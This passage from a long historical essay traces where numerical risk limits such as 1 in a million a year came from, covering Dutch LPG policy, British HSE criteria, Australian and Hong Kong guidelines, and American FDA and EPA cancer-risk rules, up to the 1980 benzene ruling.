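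Van Trier used Starr's factor of 1,000, which Otway and Cohen criticized in detail that same year. It gave him a standard of 1 in a billion a year, which no industry could meet. If all of the roughly 14 million people then living in the Netherlands had faced that risk, one of them would have died about every 70 years. Van Trier equated this level of risk with that of dying in a natural disaster, but Buschmann put the risk of dying in a natural disaster in the United States at 1 in a million.

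The government eventually chose 1 in a million for people living near factories, whose risk is involuntary. Van Trier had reserved that figure for voluntary risks. This suggests that the Dutch had no settled view in the 1970s of how much risk a factory could impose on its neighbours.

### The LPG policy

The policy began with liquefied petroleum gas (LPG), which Dutch drivers bought at filling stations, often close to houses. In 1978 TNO, a Dutch research organisation, began studying the safety of all LPG activities in the Netherlands. The study measured risk in three ways: the expected number of deaths, the chance of death for a person at a given place, and the chance that an accident would kill a given number of people. The last two became the location-based risk and societal risk of the later Dutch rules.

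TNO did not say how much risk was acceptable. It regarded that as a political decision, which also depended on economic and environmental considerations. Ministers made the decision in a policy paper on LPG that went to parliament in the 1983–84 session. The paper contained norms for both individual and societal risk from LPG. In the explanatory note to a draft decree, *Besluit kwaliteitseisen externe veiligheid inrichtingen milieubeheer* (Staatscourant, 2002), the government described the paper as the first outline of its approach.

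### The reasons ministers gave in 1985

The Health Council of the Netherlands' *Principles of radiological protection* (1994) summarises an appendix to a 1985 policy document in which ministers gave some of their reasoning. They set the maximum annual risk of sudden death from industrial accidents at 1 in a million for any one installation and 1 in 100,000 for all installations together, and supported each figure with a comparison.

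Dutch policymakers compared the risk limit for one installation with the death rate of the safest age group in the country. About 1 in 10,000 people aged 12 to 16 died each year from all causes, and 1 in a million is 1% of that. Exposure to ten installations at the limit would therefore add 10% to a teenager's annual chance of dying.

They compared the limit for all installations with the limit on the public's exposure to radiation, 1 millisievert a year. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), whose recommendations most countries follow, had estimated in 1977 that each sievert carried a 1% chance of fatal cancer:

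0.001 sievert × 0.01 per sievert = 1 in 100,000

The first comparison helps explain why the Danes, more than 20 years later, derived the number from the death rate of young girls. They probably took the argument from the Dutch along with the number, so the two derivations should count as one.

The appendix also casts doubt on the comparison with traffic deaths that TU Delft and Ale use, because the Health Council says ministers based their reasoning on teenagers' deaths from all causes. Under this official explanation, regulators wouldn't have to lower the limit just because roads became safer, but they would have to lower it whenever teenagers' overall death rate fell.

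The comparison with radiation soon became outdated. By 1990 the ICRP had raised its estimate of radiation risk to 5% per sievert, which means 1 millisievert carries a risk of 1 in 20,000. That is five times the Dutch maximum for all installations, but ministers did not change the maximum.

Britain and the Netherlands reached their figures less independently than the separate derivations suggest, because both looked to radiation protection for support. Neither government seems to have copied the other's limit. HSE probably took its factor of ten between workers and the public from radiation dose limits, but its ceiling for one plant was still ten times higher than the Dutch maximum for all plants together.

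### Which account of the origin is right?

The Health Council also describes the limit for a single source as the limit for all sources divided by ten. In 1990 the government presented its radiation limits this way, but it had taken both figures from its policy on industrial accidents, so the division doesn't explain where they originally came from. The choice of ten sources is also debatable, since German railway engineers assumed 20 technical systems in a similar calculation.

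The government later dropped the limit for all sources. The Staatscourant draft sets no limit on the combined risk from several sites, because officials thought it would be too hard to apply and enforce. They added that the combined risk from neighbouring sites did not exceed 1 in 100,000 in practice. If 1 in a million was originally set as a tenth of a larger allowance, the rules have kept the 1 in a million limit but no longer include the larger allowance.

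Jongejan cites a 1998 work by Roodbol and a 2002 ministry document for his explanation that officials weighed costs against benefits. He adds that the government had a special budget for removing the conflicts that its new limits created between hazardous sites and buildings. This account is compatible with the official one, because officials could have used the comparison with teenagers to show that 1 in a million was a small risk, while the budget determined whether the country could afford such a strict limit.

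Under the draft decree, existing offices and hotels could remain where the risk was up to 1 in 100,000, because clearing them would have been disproportionately expensive. This shows that cost determined the exceptions, but the evidence that it determined the limit itself is second-hand.

Jongejan also mentions an American origin. Kelly and Cardon traced 1 in a million to a cancer study whose authors needed a definition of negligible risk. Dutch experts on carcinogens certainly knew the American figure by 1984, but it applied to exposure over a lifetime. Using it as a yearly limit would have made it about 70 times looser.

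The comparison with the safest age group is the best-documented explanation, but it is documented as the official justification and may not be how anyone first arrived at the figure. The LPG paper had already set norms for individual risk, and in the Health Council's summary the figure "was shown to be" 1% of the teenagers' death rate, which sounds more like a check than a derivation. HSE used road deaths in the same way.

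Ale (2023) recalls in *Third-Party Risk Policies in the Netherlands* that, after some 25 years of the policy, the national council that advised the government on planning and the environment had to ask how it had come about. Ale, who had worked on the policy from its early stages, wrote the council a history.

### "Premises for Risk Management" and the negligible level

In 1989 ministers extended the LPG approach to other hazards in "Premises for Risk Management", an annex to the first national environmental policy plan. They wanted to protect people equally against industrial accidents, radiation and toxic substances, so they set the same maximum of 1 in a million a year for each source.

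The new policy also had a lower level, at 1% of the maximum. Ministers regarded a risk below 1 in 100 million a year from one source as negligible. The Dutch scheme then had the same shape as the British one but was a hundred times stricter throughout:

| | Britain | Netherlands, until 1993 |
|---|---|---|
| Level above which the regulator refuses the risk | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| Level below which the risk needs little or no further attention | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 million |

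The negligible level was demanding when applied to radiation. The 1990 policy required existing sources to stay below the maximum level and new ones to stay below the negligible level from the start. The government converted the negligible level into a dose of 0.0004 millisieverts a year, which a person exposed to the average British dose receives about every 80 minutes.

For industrial accidents, it was difficult to prove that a risk met the negligible level. In the earlier example, a release from the chemical store has a 0.1 probability of killing a person at the nearby house, so the owner would have to show that the store releases gas no more than once in 10 million years. No company has operating records that could support such a claim.

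In 1993, after discussions with parliament, ministers abolished the negligible level for both radiation and industrial accidents. RIVM, the national institute for public health, writes that the aim of reducing people's exposure to a negligible amount of radiation had proved unrealistic. The figure remained in radiation licensing as a "secondary level". Below it, the authorities did not prioritise further reductions, but the operator still had to keep the risk as low as reasonably achievable. This was much like the British treatment of broadly acceptable risks.

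Equal treatment of different hazards did not last either. The government later proposed to raise the limit for one radiation source from 0.04 to 0.1 millisieverts a year, and the limit for all sources from 0.4 to 1. In the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, a member named Vos objected that this abandoned the policy of treating radiation like other environmental risks. She had a point, because on the ICRP's newer estimate, 0.1 millisieverts carries a risk of 5 in a million, five times the limit for a chemical plant.

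Both ends of the band appear together in one Dutch proposal, which was for workers, not the public. In 1992 the national board for occupational health and safety discussed exposure to substances that cause cancer by damaging DNA. *Introduction of the concept of risk within safety science in The Netherlands* reports that the employees' delegates wanted workers to face a risk of no more than 1 in a million a year, the same limit as for the general public. The employers' delegates preferred 1 in 10,000, which they described as the standard for fatal accidents in safe industries. As a compromise, the board made the employees' figure the target and the employers' figure the maximum.

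### The Health Council's objections

In 1991 the president of the Health Council of the Netherlands, which advises the government on science, asked a committee to examine the assumptions behind "Premises for Risk Management". The committee's final report, *Risk is more than just a number* (1996), argues that a few numerical limits are inadequate for judging risks as different as those from a refinery, a polluted field and an airport.

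One complaint was that a fixed limit makes no formal allowance for benefits, so the authority must refuse a plant whose risk exceeds 1 in a million, however useful the plant is. The ICRP, by contrast, first asks whether an activity does more good than harm. A fixed limit also takes no account of the cost of complying. The committee reproduced American estimates in which cervical cancer screening for older women added a year of life at no cost, while radiation controls on coal-fired boilers cost $2.6 million for each year added.

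The committee also thought that the chance of death was too narrow a measure. By that measure, smoking was a far greater danger in the Netherlands than benzene at work, yet the government applied its strictest rules to benzene and addressed smoking mainly through information. This difference is hard to understand from the probability of death alone, but it makes more sense when one also considers who chose the risk.

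Another Health Council committee had made a related criticism of the radiation policy in 1994. An industrial accident harms some people and leaves others untouched, whereas a low dose of radiation slightly raises everyone's chance of developing cancer, mostly in old age. Equal limits on the chance of death therefore don't provide equal protection. Analysts of industrial accidents also usually count only deaths within two or three weeks, so deaths from cancers that appeared ten years after a toxic release would not count towards the location-based risk.

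The government had a reasonable answer to the complaint about benefits. In its fourth environmental policy plan, from 2001, it treated the individual limit as a minimum level of protection that every citizen could count on. That guarantee would mean little if authorities could waive it for a profitable enough plant. Under the plan, authorities would instead weigh benefits when they considered societal risk, where they had to justify their decisions but faced no binding limit. This doesn't answer the committee's other complaint, that the policy had no good way to deal with many small risks that add up.

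For routine problems, the committee regarded strict numerical limits as one sensible option, alongside weighing costs against risk reduction and letting companies regulate themselves under supervision. It wanted a broader debate on strategic questions, such as the development of the port of Rotterdam. LPG filling stations were a routine problem, because the country had many similar ones. The limit was therefore probably easier to defend for them than for the much more varied activities to which ministers later applied it.

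### From policy to law

For nearly 20 years, judges used the limit as a starting point, but it was unclear whether it legally bound local authorities. The rules also required new LPG stations to keep a minimum distance from houses, but did not require councils to keep the same distance when they planned new houses near an existing station.

The environment minister promised a decree in 1993. Officials then spent years discussing which level of government should set the limits and how strictly they should bind planners. The explosion of a fireworks depot in Enschede in 2000, which killed 22 people, sped up the process, and the government published its draft in February 2002. That autumn, while the government was still turning 1 in a million into law, the junior environment minister asked RIVM for the scientific groundwork for a more rational risk policy, which led to RIVM's *Nuchter omgaan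 met risico's* (2003).

The final decree followed in 2004. Few operators need to calculate a risk to comply with the limit. In the draft, officials expected more than 90% of the sites concerned to use standard tables, which convert 1 in a million into a distance in metres for each type of site.

The Environment and Planning Act replaced the decree in January 2024. The rules under the Act kept 1 in a million a year as a binding limit for homes, schools and hospitals, and required authorities to take the same figure into account for less vulnerable buildings.

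## How the numbers reached Hong Kong, Australia and beyond

Western Australia adopted a limit of 1 in a million a year for residential areas in May 1987, nine months before HSE published *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations*. The Dutch limits for LPG went to parliament even earlier, in February 1984. Neither could have come from HSE's document, so the limits did not spread simply by Britain publishing its figures and everyone else adopting them.

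The Netherlands is a more plausible source, since its government was the first of these to use 1 in a million as the maximum risk a plant could impose on people's homes. Dutch officials and their consultants also had contacts in Britain, Australia and Hong Kong, but the records of those contacts mostly concern methods, definitions and legal principles, and rarely the limits.

### The order of events

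| Date | Place | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1976–84 | Britain | The Advisory Committee on Major Hazards produces three reports |
| 1978 | Britain | HSE publishes its first Canvey Island study |
| 1981 | Netherlands | The consultants Cremer and Warner report on six sites in Rijnmond, near Rotterdam |
| February 1984 | Netherlands | Ministers send parliament limits on individual and societal risk from LPG |
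| 1985 | Netherlands | Ministers explain the figure of 1 in a million |
| December 1986 | Hong Kong | The government sets up a committee on hazardous installations |
| May 1987 | Western Australia | The Environmental Protection Authority adopts 1 in a million for residential areas |
| February 1988 | Britain | HSE publishes its document on nuclear risk |
| 1988 | Hong Kong | Officials begin to use interim guidelines |
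| 1989 | Britain | HSE publishes criteria for building near chemical plants |
| 1989 | Hong Kong | The consultancy Technica reassesses the risks on Tsing Yi island |
| 1990 | New South Wales | The planning department publishes its criteria |
| February 1992 | Western Australia | The Environmental Protection Authority revises its criteria |
| 1992 | Britain | HSE revises its nuclear document |
| 1993 | Hong Kong | The government adopts final guidelines |

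The dates allow for British influence on Western Australia, since officials in Perth could have read the Advisory Committee's three reports before 1987. UKOPA (2025), an association of British pipeline operators, describes those reports as the basis for HSE's criteria on harm.

The date of Hong Kong's interim guidelines is uncertain. *A Three-Decade Review of Risk Management Efforts in Hong Kong* (Hung and Lee, 2020) says the government published and adopted them early in 1990. The government's annual reports, *The Environment*, date them to 1988, and another edition mentions more than four years' experience of applying them. Officials probably used the guidelines for a while before publishing them. On either date, Hong Kong could have drawn on HSE's document.

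### From Canvey Island to Rotterdam

The clearest link is from Britain to the Netherlands. Ale writes that HSE's investigation of Canvey Island inspired a study of six sites in Rijnmond, the port and industrial area west of Rotterdam. The area had about two million residents and a third of Europe's refinery capacity. In 1968 an explosion at a Shell works there killed two people and damaged thousands of houses. In 1978 the Rijnmond authority, which governed the area, drew up a programme of safety research, and a committee on residents' safety commissioned the study from Cremer and Warner.

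The study showed that engineers could calculate the risk from a chemical plant, but the work was slow and very expensive. The environment ministry therefore took over the development of software to automate it, and Technica wrote the program that became SAFETI. The chemical companies that had taken part in the study refused to contribute, saying they would not help build weapons for the "enemy".

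The Dutch thus took a way of calculating risk from Britain. They could not have taken a limit for one person from the Canvey study, because the political judgement that followed it concerned accidents killing hundreds. Ale gives one reason the Dutch wanted such a limit. The committee preparing the LPG policy was comparing alternatives to find the safest one at a reasonable cost, and its chairman, Gruijters, asked whether that search should be allowed to stop somewhere. The committee concluded that it could stop if the government set general limits, as it already did for pollution. This does not explain why the Dutch settled on 1 in a million.

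HSE has described one transfer of a risk figure in enough detail for anyone to check each step. An official study of the transport of dangerous substances used the societal risk that ministers had judged just tolerable at Canvey as a benchmark for other ports. To get a national figure, the analysts divided Canvey's risk by the tonnage handled there and multiplied the result by the national tonnage. HSE called this "reading across" and justified it by the similarity of the hazards. No comparable record shows how a limit on individual risk passed from one of these governments to another in the 1980s.

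### David Slater and John Rimington

The engineer David Slater headed Technica while the Dutch were developing their policy. By 1992 he was chief inspector of Britain's pollution inspectorate, and HSE thanked him for his advice on the revised nuclear document. So HSE had an adviser who knew the Dutch policy well.

But the Dutch limits were then eight years old, and HSE had published its own figures four years earlier. HSE kept both of its figures, so if Slater recommended the Dutch limit, HSE did not follow him. His career is better evidence that regulators could know each other's limits well and still disagree about them.

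Advice also went the other way, from Britain to the Netherlands. In 2003 the Dutch social affairs ministry published a report on British experience that it had commissioned from John Rimington, HSE's former director general, with Jim McQuaid and Vladimir Trbojevic.

The report came 19 years after the LPG limits and was about protecting workers. Dutch officials were considering combining all the risks in a person's job into a single "risk dose", much as radiation workers add up their exposure. Rimington and colleagues advised against this and called the analogy with radiation "very misleading". Instruments can measure the dose from a radioactive source, whereas most accidents at work depend on what the worker does.

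They also thought the Dutch might be more inclined to treat a calculated risk as an objective fact. The British regarded it mainly as the product of a particular model and its assumptions, useful for ranking dangers and finding weak points in a plant. If this is right, a risk of 1 in a million has a different status in the two countries even when engineers calculate it the same way.

### Western Australia's early limit

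Western Australia's original guidelines classed a risk below 1 in a million a year in a residential zone as small enough to accept and a risk above 10 in a million as too high, according to the state Environmental Protection Authority's *Criteria for the assessment of risk from industry* (1992). Anything in between needed further evaluation.

Dutch ministers had used the same two figures in 1985, as the maximums for one installation and for all installations together. HSE used them in 1989 as the bounds for its advice on housing, though it measured the risk of a dangerous dose. Three governments published the same two figures within five years, each with a different meaning. Officials may have heard about each other's figures and adapted them to their own purposes, or they may all have preferred powers of ten.

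The Environmental Protection Authority gave its reasons in a longer paper in May 1992. It wrote that risk criteria should reflect society's "value judgements", which it had sought through public consultation before publishing the 1987 guidelines and again in its review. It added that more than four years of use had shown the limit to be "practical, workable and appropriate". But that experience can't explain how the authority first chose the limit, and the paper neither cites a foreign limit nor describes what people said in the earlier consultation.

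Foreign regulators contributed to the review that began in December 1990. The authority listed submissions from HSE, the Dutch environment ministry, Singapore's pollution control department and Technica, as well as from local councils and companies such as BP and ICI. It had adopted its limit of 1 in a million more than three years earlier, so these submissions can't explain the limit, but they show that by the early 1990s officials in Perth were in direct contact with the main users of such figures.

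The match with the Dutch figure is only moderate evidence of copying. If a regulator working alone had a one in three chance of choosing 1 in a million, and a regulator copying the Dutch was certain to choose it, the match would triple the odds of copying. Someone who began by thinking copying and independence equally likely would then put the probability of copying at 75%.

The authority followed foreign practice only in part when it revised its criteria. It dropped the upper level of 10 in a million for housing because it had in practice required new plants to meet the lower one. It also declined to set numerical limits on societal risk, which the Netherlands and Hong Kong already had, saying the subject needed more research. Its limit for homes covers the combined risk from all the hazardous industry in an area. A household near three plants therefore has the same protection as one near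 a single plant, which neither the British ceiling nor the present Dutch limit guarantees.

### A sentence that two Australian states share

The stronger evidence of copying is within Australia. In 1992 Western Australia added a figure of half in a million a year for places such as schools and hospitals, and a target of 50 in a million a year at the boundary of an industrial site. New South Wales, which first published its basic criteria in 1990, uses the same two figures for the same kinds of land. Two regulators are much less likely to choose both of these figures independently than to choose a round 1 in a million.

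The wording also matches. Both states explain that the limit for homes assumes people are exposed "24 hours a day and continuously day after day for the whole year", and both add that this is not so in practice, which makes the approach conservative. One state's officials almost certainly worked from the other's text. The New South Wales wording is from the 2011 edition, so either state could have copied the sentence from the other, but the dates suggest that the figures of a half and 50 went from east to west.

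Western Australia loosened one of the figures. New South Wales says schools and hospitals should not be exposed to a risk of more than 0.5 in a million a year, while Western Australia accepts a risk between 0.5 and 1 in a million.

Western Australia published the limit of 1 in a million for homes three years before New South Wales did, so New South Wales may have taken it from there. Both states could also have taken it from the Netherlands. Either way, the two limits should not count as independent judgements about how much risk people will tolerate.

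### The reasons New South Wales gave

The New South Wales Department of Planning's *Risk Criteria for Land Use Safety Planning* (2011) rests the limit on a general principle, that a risk imposed on people should be low compared with the risks they already know and tolerate. The first edition illustrated this with figures compiled in 1989 by D. J. Higson of the Australian Nuclear Science and Technology Organisation:

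| Cause of death in New South Wales | Deaths per million people per year |
|---|---|
| Travelling by motor vehicle | 145 |
| Accidents at home | 110 |
| Homicide | 20 |
| Fires and accidental burns | 10 |
| Electrocution outside industry | 3 |
| Lightning | 0.1 |

Risks of 1 and 2 in a million are both low by these standards, and the department could have defended 5 in a million by comparing it with the risk from homicide or fire. The principle rules out a limit of 1 in 10,000, which would be close to the risk of an accident at home, but it allows many lower limits.

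The 2011 edition also compares the limit with death rates by age. Among girls aged 5 to 14 the rate was 115 in a million, so the limit would add about 0.9% to their chance of dying in a year. This is close to the 1% that Dutch ministers and the Danish consultant used to justify the same number, although the department didn't work out the percentage. The death rates are for the United Kingdom in 1999, nine years too late to have influenced the choice of limit. Since the department is Australian, it probably took them from a British source. It used them to defend a limit on residential risk that HSE has never applied to existing plants.

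The department also wrote that its approach was consistent with that of "most authorities nationally and internationally". By 2011 this was true of the general approach, but it was weaker support for the limit itself because some of those authorities had probably looked to New South Wales for guidance.

ALARP came from Britain, partly through the courts. Judges in New South Wales have described "reasonably practicable" as a narrower term than "physically possible", and have weighed the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it. Lord Justice Asquith had used almost the same words in a British case against the National Coal Board. Australian courts often follow British precedents, so the department could adopt ALARP as a familiar legal idea while declining to endorse the figures that HSE attached to it.

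Local evidence shaped other parts of the criteria. The department refined its provisional limits on societal risk after studying the industrial areas around Port Botany in Sydney. It also kept its criterion for injury from heat because experience had shown that plants could meet it.

### Why Hong Kong chose a looser limit

Hong Kong was a British colony until 1997, and its rules borrow a good deal from British ones. Officials treat a site as potentially hazardous if it holds, for example, at least 25 tonnes of LPG. Hung and Lee, of Hong Kong's Environmental Protection Department, write that these thresholds generally follow British regulations of 1982, with changes to suit local conditions. The interim guidelines had only divided societal risk into acceptable and unacceptable, and the 1993 guidelines also added a region in which ALARP applies.

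The limit on individual risk, 1 in 100,000 a year, has no such clear origin. Hung and Lee say the government's policy is to reduce risks to "internationally acceptable levels", which suggests officials looked abroad for a figure. In its report for 1990, *The Environment*, the government called setting such standards "contentious" and said people throughout the world were debating it vigorously.

Technica, the firm that wrote the Dutch software, may link Hong Kong's guidelines to the Netherlands. In 1988 a member of the Legislative Council asked why the government had let Shell move its depots to Tsing Yi on the basis of an assessment by Shell's own consultants, before officials had finished assessing the whole island (Legislative Council of Hong Kong, 1988). Technica reassessed the island for the government in 1989, at about the time officials were settling their guidelines, and its staff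 could easily have described the Dutch limits to them. By 1992 officials involved in the guidelines were certainly familiar with British, Dutch and Australian criteria.

None of this shows that Technica influenced the limit. The firm was hired to calculate the risk on one island, and need not have had any say in how much risk the government tolerates. The Dutch limit for a single plant was ten times stricter than Hong Kong's limit of one in 100,000. Hong Kong's figure does match the Dutch maximum for all installations together and the upper level in Western Australia's 1987 guidelines, so if officials borrowed it, it could have come from more than one source.

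Cost may better explain why Hong Kong chose a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year rather than 1 in a million. Hung and Lee report that in 1987 about 83,000 people there faced a risk above 1 in 100,000 from hazardous installations. The government had to move oil and explosives depots and improve chlorine handling at waterworks to bring that number to zero, which took until 2000. With a limit of 1 in a million, more people would have faced a risk above it, and the territory had very little spare land. Officials did not give cost as a reason, but they must have known roughly what a stricter limit would require.

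The government later described its guidelines as comparable with "the most stringent international standards". That claim is hard to defend for individual risk, because the Netherlands and both Australian states had stricter limits for new plants near homes.

Hung and Lee attribute Hong Kong's cut-off at 1,000 deaths to the city's population density, which was 6,880 people per square kilometre in 2019. The cut-off prevents developers from putting hazardous plants close to crowded districts, or crowded districts close to hazardous plants.

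The frequency at the cut-off, once in a billion years, is the same as on the Dutch limit line, so officials may have taken it from the Dutch graph. Or they may have wanted a frequency so low that it amounted to a ban, since Hung and Lee call it "effectively non-credible". Either way, the reason for having the cut-off is local.

### Singapore, New Zealand and the United Nations guide

Later adopters could learn about these systems from international bodies as well as from consultants. Four United Nations agencies produced UNIDO's *Procedural Guide for Integrated Health and Environmental Risk Assessment and Safety Management* to help countries assess large industrial areas. The guide's first volume acknowledges material from E. Blokker of the Rijnmond environmental agency and from the New South Wales Department of Planning, so Dutch and Australian practice reached officials in other countries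 with the United Nations' authority. But the volume covers how to organise a study and leaves the choice of criteria to the people carrying it out.

Singapore had been in contact with this network since at least the Western Australian review. The *QRA Technical Guidance* (2024) from its environment agency, NEA, tells companies to compare their results with NEA's criteria, rank the possible accidents and reduce the risk until it is ALARP. These instructions don't explain why the criteria have the values they do.

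In *Statement of Evidence of Jennifer Polich*, Polich (2026) told a hearing on Hutt City's district plan that New Zealand had no risk criteria of its own, so analysts had often adopted those of New South Wales. Polich, an engineer at a Sydney consultancy, gave evidence for three fuel companies. She had worked on the plans for six other areas. Four used a risk contour of 0.5 in a million a year around fuel terminals, and two used 1 in a million a year around oil and gas sites. Her evidence includes the sentence about people being exposed day after day for the whole year, which first appeared in Australia at least 34 years earlier.

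Those six plans all take their figures from New South Wales, so they are not six independent agreements on a tolerable risk. They do reflect some local judgement. Polich explains that the less strict figure was used in rural Taranaki, where few people live near the wells, and the stricter one around ports where the population might grow.

Polich also recommended half in a million for the terminals in Hutt City. New South Wales reserves that figure for places such as schools and hospitals, but she proposed it as the edge of a zone where planners would prevent unsuitable building or examine it closely. The zone was meant to protect the public and to stop new neighbours from restricting the terminals' operations. The second aim gives the fuel companies a commercial reason to prefer the stricter number.

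## The American cancer-risk range and where it came from

American environmental law uses the same two figures as the band. In its 1989 rule on benzene, *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants*, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said that the risk to a plant's most exposed neighbour should normally be no higher than about 1 in 10,000. It also aimed to keep the risk at or below 1 in a million for as many people as possible. EPA justified these figures with an American court ruling, its own earlier decisions and a survey of everyday risks, so they could give the band the independent support that the Australian and New Zealand criteria do not.

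But the American figures are lifetime cancer risks. They measure a person's extra chance of getting cancer from 70 years of exposure, whereas the band measures the chance of being killed in a year. The lower American figure originated in the regulation of drugs for cattle.

### From 1 in 100 million to 1 in a million

Shortly before Thanksgiving in 1959, traces of a cancer-causing weedkiller turned up in American cranberries, and the health secretary advised people not to buy them. According to *The Myth of 10-6 as a Definition of Acceptable Risk* (Kelly, 1991), his department then asked the National Cancer Institute how to decide what amount of a carcinogen was safe. Two of the institute's scientists replied in *"Safety" Testing of Carcinogenic Agents* (Mantel and Bryan, 1961) that no experiment could prove a dose absolutely safe. To show directly that a risk was below 1 in 100 million,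 a laboratory would have to test about 460 million mice and find no tumours.

They suggested choosing a risk small enough to call "virtual safety" and working back to a dose. For a test in which 100 mice receive a dose and none develops a tumour, the calculation goes like this:

1. Find the highest risk that is still consistent with the result. If the true risk were 4.5%, there would be a 1% chance of seeing no tumours, because 0.955^100 ≈ 0.01. The risk at the tested dose is therefore taken to be 4.5%.
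2. Assume that the risk falls slowly as the dose falls, by one standard deviation on a normal curve for each tenfold cut in the dose. Real poisons usually show a steeper fall, so this errs on the side of safety.
3. Getting from 4.5% to 1 in 100 million takes 3.917 standard deviations. The safe dose is the tested dose divided by 10^3.917, or about 8,300.

Mantel and Bryan said that 1 in 100 million was arbitrary and that other definitions might suit other conditions. Kelly quotes Mantel as saying, "We just pulled it out of a hat."

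The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) needed such a number for a legal reason. A 1958 law, the Delaney Clause, banned food additives that caused cancer in people or animals. Congress later allowed farmers to use carcinogenic drugs on livestock if tests found "no residue" in the food. Diethylstilbestrol (DES), which made cattle grow faster, caused the most concern. Doctors had also prescribed it to pregnant women, and in 1970 researchers linked it to cancer in their daughters.

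In practice, "no residue" meant less than chemists could detect. Rodricks (2019), in *When Risk Assessment Came to Washington*, recalls from his time as an FDA scientist that this made no sense as a safety standard, because FDA could allow more of a potent carcinogen than of a weak one if the potent one was harder to detect.

In 1973 FDA proposed to define "no residue" by risk instead, using Mantel and Bryan's figure of 1 in 100 million. The final rule in 1977 replaced that figure with 1 in a million. *The DES "Sensitivity of the Method" rulemakings, 1973 → 1977 → 1979*, a set of research notes, quotes the reasons FDA gave in 1979. FDA said the stricter figure had been "unduly limiting" without much benefit to public health. It wanted to allow the highest risk that would not significantly increase human cancer, so that farmers and food companies could use the products Congress had allowed.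 Outsiders had suggested figures from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 100 million. FDA admitted that it was "difficult to choose between 1 in 1 million and 1 in 10,000", and chose the more cautious figure.

So FDA considered both ends of the later EPA range defensible answers to the same question. Rodricks, who took part in the discussions, says FDA's chief lawyer, Peter Barton Hutt, proposed 1 in a million, and calls it a policy choice, not a scientific one.

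FDA's comparison with everyday risk was also misleading. To show how small 1 in a million was, FDA cited in its 1977 notice the average American's chance of dying in a motor accident, about 1 in 4,000 a year. But the cancer risk from the drug residue was for a lifetime. Over 70 years, the risk of dying in a motor accident comes to about 1 in 57, which is about 17,500 times the cancer risk, not the 250 times you get by comparing the two original figures directly.

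### A looser number and a stricter method

The change from 1 in 100 million to 1 in a million allowed a hundred times more risk, but its effect on the safe dose depended on the method of calculation. With Mantel and Bryan's curve, the safe dose in the example rises only about sevenfold, from 1/8,300 of the tested dose to about 1/1,100.

FDA later adopted a model in which risk falls in direct proportion to dose, with no safe threshold. Rodricks says that several publications had shown Mantel and Bryan's method could underestimate the risk at low doses. A straight line from a 4.5% risk at the tested dose to a risk of 1 in a million gives a safe dose of 1/45,000 of the tested dose, about five times stricter than Mantel and Bryan's. The strictness of an American figure of 1 in a million therefore depends on the method used to calculate the risk, as the strictness of the Dutch limit depends on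 SAFETI-NL.

FDA's *Regulation of Carcinogenic Compounds Used in Food-Producing Animals* (1987), as in force in August 2026, still defines an insignificant increase in risk as a maximum lifetime cancer risk of 1 in a million. This is the risk to laboratory animals, and FDA assumes that the concentration in their diet that produces it is also safe in the human diet.

### How the figure spread between agencies

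Rodricks believes FDA's 1977 rule attracted EPA's attention. EPA had many new laws to enforce and no good method for setting limits on carcinogens, since complete bans had proved impractical. Two of its experts, Elizabeth Anderson and Roy Albert, sought out Rodricks because they feared that agencies using different methods would undermine each other's credibility. The heads of five federal agencies, including FDA, EPA and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), also formed a group to keep their approaches consistent.

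The figure soon appeared in EPA's own work. In its water quality criteria for benzene, EPA (1980) wrote that the ideal concentration was zero but might not be attainable. It therefore listed concentrations of 6.6, 0.66 and 0.066 micrograms per litre, which corresponded to lifetime risks of 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million. EPA did not say which of these risks was acceptable.

The American agencies had a stated policy of agreeing with one another, so their support for 1 in a million should not count as several independent judgements.

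### Kelly's inquiry

By 1991 many agencies used 1 in a million, but few people remembered why. Kelly, a toxicologist, searched the literature and then telephoned people who might know, including staff at the White House, EPA, FDA and Greenpeace and two former heads of EPA. None of the agencies could cite a source, and someone at one federal agency told her she shouldn't be asking. Some people credited pesticide law or the chance of being struck by lightning, and one had assumed the figure was used because it "sounded like such a nice phrase".

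This is striking evidence that officials used the number without knowing its basis, as the copying explanation predicts. The number did have a basis, though, since Kelly herself traced it to FDA's rules on animal drugs, and FDA had published its reasons in 1979. Those reasons were thin, because they would also have allowed 1 in 10,000, but Kelly goes too far in calling the number "completely arbitrary".

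In her paper, she argues against spending billions of dollars on cleaning waste sites to this standard, and some of her historical claims are open to question. She writes that FDA received only two comments on its proposed rules, but FDA recalled "many comments" that 1 in 100 million was too strict. She also says that FDA never meant 1 in a million as a definition of acceptable risk. FDA did call that figure "essentially zero" in 1977, but in 1979 it discussed the same figure as "the acceptable risk level".

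Kelly's account of how the figure's role changed is better supported. The FDA had used it to mark a risk too small to bother with, and others then treated it as the highest risk they could allow. Britain and the Netherlands similarly disagree about whether the figure marks a negligible risk or the highest allowable one.

### The benzene decision of 1980

The courts decided how much freedom agencies had to set such levels. OSHA had cut the permitted concentration of benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Its policy was to reduce exposure to any carcinogen as far as industry could manage, whether or not the existing exposure was dangerous. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the new limit in July 1980. According to the ELR case summary *Industrial Union Dep't, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Inst* (1980), the evidence of harm even at 10 parts per million was "sketchy at best".

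The lead opinion, by Justice John Paul Stevens, held that OSHA had to find a "significant risk" before it could regulate. For example, he wrote that a 1 in a billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not be significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant if regularly breathing petrol vapour containing 2% benzene carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of death.

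These examples are a million times apart and are in different units, because one is the risk from a single drink and the other is the risk from repeated exposure. The second figure, 1 in 1,000, is the same number as HSE's ceiling for workers, but HSE's is a yearly risk. If the American worker breathed the vapour for a 45-year career, a total risk of 1 in 1,000 would average about 1 in 45,000 a year.

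The justices who agreed that the limit was invalid had different reasons. Justice Powell thought that the law did not require OSHA to quantify the risk in every case, but did require a reasonable relationship between costs and benefits. Justice Rehnquist thought that Congress should have decided the question itself instead of passing it to an official. The decision therefore did not set a national level of acceptable risk, but it did encourage agencies to calculate risks. *If Cumulative Risk Assessment Is the Answer, What Is the Question?* describes it as a "major push" for risk assessment within agencies.

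### The two steps of the vinyl chloride ruling

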